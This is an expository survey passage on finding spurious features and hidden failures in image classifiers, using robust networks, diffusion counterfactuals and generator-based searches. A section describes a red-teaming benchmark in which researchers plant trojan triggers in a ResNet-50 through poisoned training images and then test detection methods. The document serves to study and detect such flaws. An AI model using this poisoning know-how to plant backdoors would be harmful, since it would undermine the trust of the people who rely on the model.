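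To see what a direction represents, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and increased α_*l* by gradient ascent, using 200 steps and an l2 budget of 30. Everything that appears in the image therefore comes from the model, whereas a feature attack starts from a photograph that already shows the feature and may only strengthen it. If a bird feeder appears without a bird and the model classifies the image as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feature is probably harmful. This method depends more on perceptually aligned gradients than Barlow does, because a standard network would produce only noise.

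For each class, they made such pictures for the 128 directions with the most variance and kept the ten in which the model was most confident. A machine-learning researcher examined these alongside training images and heatmaps, taking about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

Singla and Feizi's approach, extended to all of ImageNet, had produced a longer list under looser criteria but missed the bird feeder. Its top five features for "hummingbird" all picked out similar photographs, whereas the principal components must differ from one another.

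### Confirming the failures on new photographs

Neuhaus and colleagues then searched for the failures in OpenImages, a separate collection of 9 million photographs. They sorted the photographs by α_*l* and looked for ones that contained the spurious feature but not the object. Among the top-ranked photographs for each feature, they kept those that the robust network and three standard networks all assigned to the object's class. The networks classified graffiti as "freight car", eucalyptus plants as "koala", and even bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

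These are ordinary photographs from outside the training data, not noise or hand-made edits. But Neuhaus and colleagues selected them because the models failed on them, so the photographs prove that the failure occurs without showing that a typical picture of graffiti causes it.

They collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features under a looser rule, which required only two of the four networks to be wrong, and called the dataset Spurious ImageNet. Their score for a model is the chance that it gives a real test image of a class a higher probability for that class than an image with only the spurious feature. A score of 1 means the real image always gets the higher probability, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The robust network scored 0.630.

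Their repair, SpuFix, needs no retraining. It removes the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the logit:

$$S_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = S_k(x) - \sum_{l\ \text{spurious}}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

If the logit for "hummingbird" is 12 and the bird feeder contributes 3 of that, SpuFix reduces the logit to 9. It leaves negative contributions unchanged. SpuFix raised the robust network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that some of the lost answers had been right for the wrong reason, as in images labelled "puck" where cropping had removed the puck. They also adapted SpuFix to standard networks, where the improvement was smaller, for example from 0.803 to 0.819 for the large network ConvNeXt-L, with no loss of accuracy.

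The robust network had helped select both the directions and the photographs, so it unsurprisingly gained the most. Still, this method has the most complete evidence of those that start from a robust network, because researchers found a failure through gradients, confirmed it on real photographs and then reduced it.

### Searches that do without a robust network

More recent searches often start with words. In *Clarify* (2024), researchers wrote short descriptions of a standard model's mistakes. They identified 31 problems in ImageNet that they believed no earlier study had reported, such as an association between sliding doors and cars. The pattern also held on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images. The researchers then used the descriptions to fine-tune a model.

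*SpurLens* (2025) tests multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, on the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. GPT-4 proposed 32 possible spurious features for each class, and the researchers measured how much each one affected the models' accuracy. For the tench, a freshwater fish, reeds had the largest effect on Llama 3.2 (22.0 points) and fishing rods had the largest effect on LLaVA 1.6 (18.0 points). Reeds made a difference of only 5.3 points for GPT-4o-mini. The method is quick and needs no access to a model's gradients, but a language model might never propose a feature as odd as a picture agency's watermark on apples.

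*GH-ESD* (2025) extends the search to models that locate or outline objects. A vision-language model checks each proposed explanation against specific image regions. The paper argues that earlier benchmarks focused on whole-image labels and artificial correlations, and it introduces a benchmark in which experts marked real failures of several object detectors and a segmentation model.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, return to the freight cars with a classifier that separates them from passenger cars using the representation of DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision model. To explain the classifier, they used 6,144 directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned from another vision model, and a diffusion decoder that turns an edited representation back into an image. They moved the representations of photographs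 along one direction at a time and ranked the directions by how often the resulting image changed the classifier's answer.

The spurious features again included graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had found with a robust network. A new spurious feature, automatically named "tracks", changed the model's answer in 40 verified cases. Comparing images before and after the edit showed that the name was slightly wrong, because the feature was a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture.

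Bender and colleagues then retrained the classifier with the edited images. Its average accuracy over the combinations of train type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which eliminated more than a fifth of the errors. They made the edits without a robust network or input gradients. Changing one feature and rerunning the classifier tests the cause of an error more directly than Barlow's decision trees do, as long as the decoder changes nothing else in the picture.

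## Does the method help with the models people deploy?

Most image models in use were trained in the standard way, which gives higher accuracy on ordinary photographs than adversarial training does. The strong robust ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues examined in 2026 still mislabel at least a fifth of clean images and more than a third of attacked ones. Robustness may also reduce privacy. Smith, Torp and Breuer found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) that attackers can reconstruct recognisable training faces more easily from more robust classifiers, and they suggest that readable gradients are part of the reason.

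A robust model can still help someone debug a standard one in two ways. They can use the robust model's features to describe the photographs, then look for features that correlate with the standard model's errors. They can also combine the two models' gradients when editing an image.

### Robust features as notes on the photographs

Barlow, which predicts a model's errors from a separate robust network's features, takes the first approach. Singla and colleagues point out that these features are attributes of the data and need not be represented in the model under study. For example, they report that a standard ResNet-50 misses purses more often when the robust network's buckle feature has a low value. This compares error rates between two groups of photographs, so it would be valid even if the ResNet-50 had no unit for buckles.

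People have found serious failures this way using notes written by hand. Singla and colleagues cite a commercial emotion detector that systematically failed on young children, and gender classifiers with much higher error rates for women with darker skin. Barlow's automatic notes can miss failures, however, because its decision tree can only split on features that the robust network has. Suppose a standard classifier confuses two fabrics because of their fine weave, but the robust network lost its sensitivity to such fine detail in adversarial training. Then no feature describes the weave, and the tree will either find nothing or pick something that happens to go with the fabric, such as a sofa. Finding no cluster of errors is therefore weak evidence that the standard classifier has no systematic failure.

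### Projecting one gradient onto a cone around another

Counterfactuals computed on a robust model explain only that model. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) aimed to make counterfactuals for any ImageNet classifier by steering a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient. With a standard classifier, the gradient alone produced images close to adversarial examples. In one case, a Swin Transformer became 99% confident that a ladybird was a weevil, although the image looked almost the same.

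Their solution takes the robust network's gradient and turns it until it lies close to the standard network's gradient. Let *v* be the standard model's gradient of the target class's log-probability, and *w* the robust model's gradient of the same quantity. The cone around *v* contains every direction within an angle α of it. If *w* already lies in the cone, the method uses *w*. Otherwise it uses the nearest point in the cone:

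$$g = \langle u, w\rangle\, u, \qquad u = \cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2} + \sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2}$$

Here *w*<sub>⊥</sub> is the part of *w* at right angles to *v*. Augustin and colleagues set α to 30°.

Suppose *v* = (1, 0) and *w* = (0, 1), so the two gradients are at right angles. Then *u* = (0.87, 0.5). Only the direction of *u* matters, because the method later scales *g* to a fixed length. Three quarters of the squared length of *u* comes from the standard gradient and one quarter from the robust one. Unrelated directions are nearly at right angles in a space with many thousands of dimensions, so mixtures like this may be common.

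The complete edit works as follows.

1. Add noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of a 200-step diffusion process. This keeps the rough layout and removes the detail.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the clean image, and compute both classifiers' gradients through that estimate.
3. Project the robust gradient onto the cone and scale the result to a fixed length.
4. Subtract a scaled gradient of the l1 distance from the original photograph, which discourages unnecessary changes.
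5. Shift the next denoising step in the resulting direction, and repeat until no noise remains.

The diffusion model had no class labels in training, so the features of the target class have to come from the classifiers. The projected direction also raises the standard model's log-probability, as long as the two gradients are less than 120° apart. For a very small step, the rate of increase is at least 87% of the maximum, because the cosine of 30° is 0.87.

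That guarantee covers the predicted probability, but not which model supplied the visible content. Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1° to 50°. At 15° or less, the edits often showed no features of the target class, while at 30° or more they all did. If the two models' gradients are at right angles, the robust gradient contributes 7% of the combined gradient's squared length at 15° and 25% at 30°. So the edits become meaningful only once the robust model has enough influence on them. Augustin and colleagues kept the angle at 30° to stay close to the model they wanted to explain.

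They also ran a user study with 20 researchers in machine learning and related fields. The participants compared the method with the sparse l1.5 edits of Boreiko and colleagues and with Blended Diffusion, an earlier diffusion-based editor. For each edit, they could tick any number of the three descriptions. The table also includes the FID from a separate test.

| Method | Meaningful features of the target class | Realistic | Subtle but understandable | FID |
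|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion counterfactuals | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% | 17.6 |
| Sparse l1.5 edits | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% | 25.6 |
| Blended Diffusion | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% | 27.9 |

Blended Diffusion scored highest on realism partly because it sometimes left the photograph almost unchanged. When it was supposed to turn a siamang into a gorilla, 80% of participants called the result realistic, but only 20% saw meaningful features of a gorilla.

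More importantly, this study did not test the cone projection. It used all three methods to explain a robust ResNet-50, which does not require a second model. The results show that a diffusion model improves edits for a robust classifier, but they are not evidence that the projected edits explain a standard one.

### Edits for a network that has learned nothing

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested the projection by editing 50 photographs from each of six classes towards a similar class, such as cheetahs towards leopards, with and without it. One of the networks they tried to explain was an AlexNet with random weights. They used other trained networks to label the edited images and check whether they showed the target class. The last two columns average the results from those networks.

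| Network explained | Gives the target label itself: projection | No projection | Other networks give the target label: projection | No projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 95% | 83% | 40% | 8% |
| Swin-L | 90% | 71% | 45% | 12% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 98% | 38% | 7% |
| AlexNet, random weights | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |

Without the projection, the standard networks' edits fooled the network under study but almost no one else. With it, far more of the edits resembled the target class, as intended. But the random network's edits also reached the target class in nearly a fifth of cases. That network has learned nothing about leopards, so the robust network must have supplied the content of those edits.

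Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every edit that the network under study does not assign to the target class. This would remove all the edits for the random network, but it is a weak filter for a trained standard network, because a tiny adversarial change to the image can switch that network's label. An edit could show leopard spots that come from a robust network, yet pass the filter only because it also contains a pattern nobody can see.

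They also see the low agreement between networks as a reason to trust the standard classifiers less, since these seem to rely on features unimportant to the class. That fits Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on non-robust features. But the networks might also disagree because the edits were too faint or stopped too early.

The projection did not help every model. For SimCLR, a self-supervised network that learns its features without labels, the projection lowered the share of edits classified as the target from 57% to 45%. Väth and colleagues suspect that SimCLR's gradients differed so much from the robust network's that the compromise between them was not a useful direction for editing.

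Augustin and colleagues offer some evidence in the other direction. When they replaced the robust network used for the projection with two others, the edits changed only about as much as they do between runs with different random noise. The choice among those robust networks therefore hardly matters, but the content may still come from them rather than from the standard model, since they may all produce similar leopard features.

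### How far the two kinds of model differ

A robust model would be a safe substitute if adversarial training left its features more or less as they were. Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues, in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, compared standard and robust networks layer by layer on CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers arrange the same images in the same way. Let each row of *X* and *Y* hold the two layers' activations for one image, after subtracting each unit's average. Then

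$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖<sub>*F*</sub> is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The value is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated.

The similarity between standard and robust networks of the same architecture was very low. In a standard network, neighbouring layers form blocks, and the layers within a block resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the network. In a robust network, even distant layers were similar, which Cianfarani and colleagues interpret as a lack of specialisation. A larger training budget made distant layers more similar, and making the network up to ten times wider barely reduced that similarity.

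Two layers can share features and still have a low CKA. Suppose one layer has a single unit that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another layer has the same unit plus 99 equally strong ones that respond to unrelated things. The CKA is then 1/√100 = 0.1, even though the second layer contains everything in the first. Similarly, a standard and a robust network might both have a direction for buckles but differ in most other respects. The result therefore shows that the two representations are not interchangeable, but whether they share a particular feature has to be tested for that feature.

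For debugging, it matters more whether the two kinds of model have the same bad habits. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. They first proved a result for linear models that predict a number from core and spurious features. For normally distributed data, the worst-case squared error of a model with weights θ is

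$$L = \left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2 + \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

where σ<sub>θ</sub>² is the ordinary mean squared error and ‖θ‖<sub>*q*</sub> is the dual norm of the attack. With no attack, ε is 0 and the formula reduces to the ordinary error. With an attack, training also has a reason to keep the dual norm small, and spurious features can help with that.

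Suppose a spurious feature is almost an exact copy of a core feature in the training data. A model can put all its weight on the core feature, with weights (1, 0), or split it evenly, with weights (0.5, 0.5). The two models make nearly the same predictions, but splitting the weight forces an l2 attacker to spread the budget over both features. The damage is proportional to the l2 norm of the weights, which falls from 1 to 0.71.

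Under an l-infinity attack, the damage depends on the l1 norm of the weights, which is 1 either way, so splitting doesn't help. That changes if the spurious feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, for example, a weight of one third gives the same prediction with a third of the damage.

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained with l2 budgets and half with l-infinity budgets, with standard ones. They used ImageNet-9, a set of composite pictures in nine broad classes, and replaced each background with one from the same class or a random one. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network relies on backgrounds. Nine of the ten l2-trained networks and five of the ten l-infinity-trained ones had a larger difference than the standard networks. The most strongly l2-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy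 when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

Moayeri and colleagues found a similar result on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. After they retrained only the final layer, all ten l2-trained networks and six of the ten l-infinity-trained ones lost more accuracy than the standard networks when the background did not match the bird.

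The robust networks' generally lower accuracy does not explain this. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to whole images, robust and standard networks kept about the same share of their ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual settings, the robust networks kept a smaller share. ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and the objects' rotation, so it is less specific evidence about backgrounds than the composite pictures are.

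Barlow's feature extractor is a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 3, so it belongs to the group with the clearest increase in background reliance. This does no harm if the features are used only to describe photographs, because a feature for greenery can measure greenery accurately however the network uses it to classify images. But someone who studies the robust network's decisions and assumes that the deployed model decides the same way may conclude that the deployed model relies on backgrounds much more than it does.

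Edits made with a robust model's gradients may also miss a deployed model's dependence on texture. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) generated images of objects that an adversarially trained vision transformer recognised with high confidence, but to which a standard one of the same size gave almost no probability. The objects kept their shapes but acquired smooth, cartoon-like surfaces with little texture, which suggests that the standard model needed texture more than the robust one did. An edit based on the robust model's gradient might therefore change an animal's outline without revealing that the deployed model relies on the coat's texture.

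Some findings carry over. Boreiko and colleagues discovered the Granny Smith watermark with a robust network, then showed that it also misled two models without adversarial training. With the cone projection, however, text appeared in the robust network's edits towards "Granny Smith" but not in the edits for Swin and ConvNeXt. Augustin and colleagues think that training on a larger set of photographs may have weakened the cue's effect on these two models. Someone who saw only the projected edits could wrongly conclude that the watermark has no effect on Swin and ConvNeXt.

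Other cues appeared in the edits for all three models, though to different degrees. Edits towards "bee" added flowers, and edits towards "tiger cat" added the face of a tiger. The tiger faces exposed an error in ImageNet, whose training images for "tiger cat" include actual tigers.

### Attacks that a person can recognise

Several other methods look for failures in the deployed model itself and need no robust network. One is the feature-level attack, which changes the internal activations of an image generator rather than changing each pixel separately, as an ordinary attack does. The generator produces a patch from these activations, and gradient ascent adjusts them until the patch makes the classifier predict a particular wrong class when pasted into many photographs. Because the generator tends to produce recognisable things, a person may be able to say what the patch shows.

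In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this and other methods on flaws they had planted, called trojans. A trojan makes the network give a wrong answer chosen in advance when the image contains a trigger. They planted 12 trojans of three types by fine-tuning a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a small share of altered or mislabelled images, which lowered its clean accuracy by 2.9 points.

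| Type of trojan | Example | Altered training images, per trojan | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style | Jaguar-like patterning makes it answer "vizsla" | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 30.8% to 42.8% |

The test with natural objects is the most realistic because the researchers changed only the labels of photographs that already contained the object. A network could learn that kind of association between an object and a label from ordinary data.

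Casper and colleagues compared nine methods that construct revealing images from scratch. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for each trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and none generally worked for the style trojans.

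SNAFUE and two versions of the feature-level attack were among the best methods. SNAFUE takes the patches from a feature-level attack, searches a collection of natural images for ones that produce similar activations in the network, and keeps those that fool the classifier best. Anyone can paste one of these natural images into another photograph to confirm the failure. Combining all the methods did slightly better than any one of them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

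Pictures of single internal units were less useful than pictures made by maximising the target class's score. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several units together, and that most single units add distractions. Methods that explain failures one feature at a time may have the same problem, though pictures of a robust network's units might be more useful.

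They also gave 16 saliency methods the easier task of highlighting the trigger in images that already contained it. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

The benchmark is a limited guide to real debugging because it covers only 12 trojans, and planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real flaws may be harder to find. It also did not test gradients from adversarially trained models. A separate robust network trained on clean photographs would not have learned to associate forks with the label "cicada", so projecting its gradient onto the cone would probably produce a cicada and hide the flaw. If a robust network were trained on the same altered data, it might learn the association, and its gradient might show a fork. Training such a network would be a fair test of whether readable gradients reveal flaws that nobody suspects.

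Feature-level attacks need the deployed model's gradients and a suitable generator. Robust gradients still have an advantage where no good generator exists, as may be the case for unusual types of medical scan, because adversarial training needs only labelled images.

### Searching with an image generator

*DiG-IN* goes further and lets the generator draw the whole picture. It uses Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. With a deterministic sampler, the finished image depends only on the starting noise and the text information supplied at each step. One can therefore compute how any quantity measured on the image changes with these inputs, and adjust them by gradient ascent. To find an image on which two classifiers *f* and *g* disagree about class *y*, for example, the method maximises

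$$P_f(y\mid x) - P_g(y\mid x)$$

over the images *x* that the generator can produce.

Augustin and colleagues used this to compare a standard ConvNeXt with CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names. They found groups of images that CLIP mislabels because of words in the class names. It called a waffle a "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table a "wooden spoon". It also called stone arch bridges "steel arch bridges", although ImageNet has a separate class, "viaduct", for them. CLIP made the same errors on real photographs from a large web collection. In the ImageNet validation set, it mislabelled 7 of the 50 viaducts (14%) as steel arch bridges.

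To examine those errors, they edited images of misclassified viaducts towards the correct label. The edits changed the shape of the arch, so CLIP seems to separate the two classes partly by shape and to mistake narrow stone bridges for steel ones. This process follows the same order as good debugging with robust gradients, from a generated image to real photographs and then to individual errors, and it works directly on the kind of model people use.

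In a user study, participants compared these counterfactuals with those made using the cone projection.

| | With cone projection | *DiG-IN* |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Meaningful features of the target class | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Mainly the object changed | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Preferred overall | 18.1% | 59.5% |

The remaining 22.5% of answers rated the two equally good. But the study again measured how the pictures looked, not whether they explained the classifier. The method makes a counterfactual by writing a caption for the photograph and replacing the name of the class, so that "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach". Stable Diffusion draws a first version of the edit from the new caption, and the classifier's gradient then adjusts it. Much of the cat may therefore come from Stable Diffusion. The random-network test that exposed the weakness of the cone projection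 would be useful here too.

The generator has a clearer advantage for examining features that a robust network has already found. Singla and Feizi had marked one feature for "fiddler crab" as spurious. Their feature attack raised its activation further than *DiG-IN* did, but drew artificial patterns and mostly lowered the model's confidence in the class. *DiG-IN* added sand when raising the activation and removed sand when lowering it. The model's confidence changed sharply, although the crab stayed almost the same. In another test, *DiG-IN* edited a picture of a fireboat to raise a component that Neuhaus and colleagues had linked to the great white shark. The model then classified the picture as "great white shark", although only the surface of the water had changed.

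So researchers can combine the methods, using a robust network to find a candidate feature and a generator to test it in a realistic picture. Robust gradients remain useful for images the generator cannot produce well, and they need a simpler setup. *DiG-IN* has to send gradients back through the entire diffusion process, which takes so much memory that the program must recompute intermediate results rather than store them all.

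### Searching with words or labels

People can also use words to search for a model's failures. Augustin and colleagues describe several methods of this kind from 2022 and 2023. Domino groups a model's errors in a space where images and text can be compared. HiBug and similar methods use a fixed list of attributes. Another method retrieves real photographs from the web, has people label the failures, and uses the labels and machine-written captions to refine the next search. Later methods that put failures into words include SpurLens and GH-ESD, both from 2025, and a method by Bender and colleagues from 2026.

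Most of these methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work for a commercial model whose weights are secret. But they need a vocabulary that covers the problem, and Augustin and colleagues object that a fixed list of attributes misses every failure outside it. Robust features don't require a list of words in advance, but someone still has to name them afterwards. A vision-language model could help with that.

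People who only want to find a model's errors may not need an explanation. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) uses an attack that sees only the model's labels to measure how much each image must change before its label flips. It then compares that amount with the usual amount for predictions of the same confidence. An unusually small amount suggests that the model is overconfident, so a person checks those images first.

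Bennette and colleagues judged their search by dividing the number of errors it found by the number expected from the model's confidence. Ten predictions made with 80% confidence should include about two errors, so finding five would give a ratio of 2.5. They report that the search found errors at a higher rate than expected. The method needs unlabelled images and someone to label the ones it selects. That person could then use robust features to describe what the errors have in common.

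### Language models

All of these experiments used images, including those in *SpurLens*, which tested language models on questions about pictures. Casper and colleagues list similar work on language as future research. They note that earlier researchers used attribution methods to find bugs in language models, but only to guide local searches for adversarial text.

The image method does not transfer directly to language models, because text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a list of numbers, and a small step along the gradient usually ends at numbers that correspond to no word. Moving to the nearest real word is a much larger change than the gradient describes. Even if adversarial training made these gradients more orderly, people could not read them as an edited sentence the way they can look at an edited photograph.
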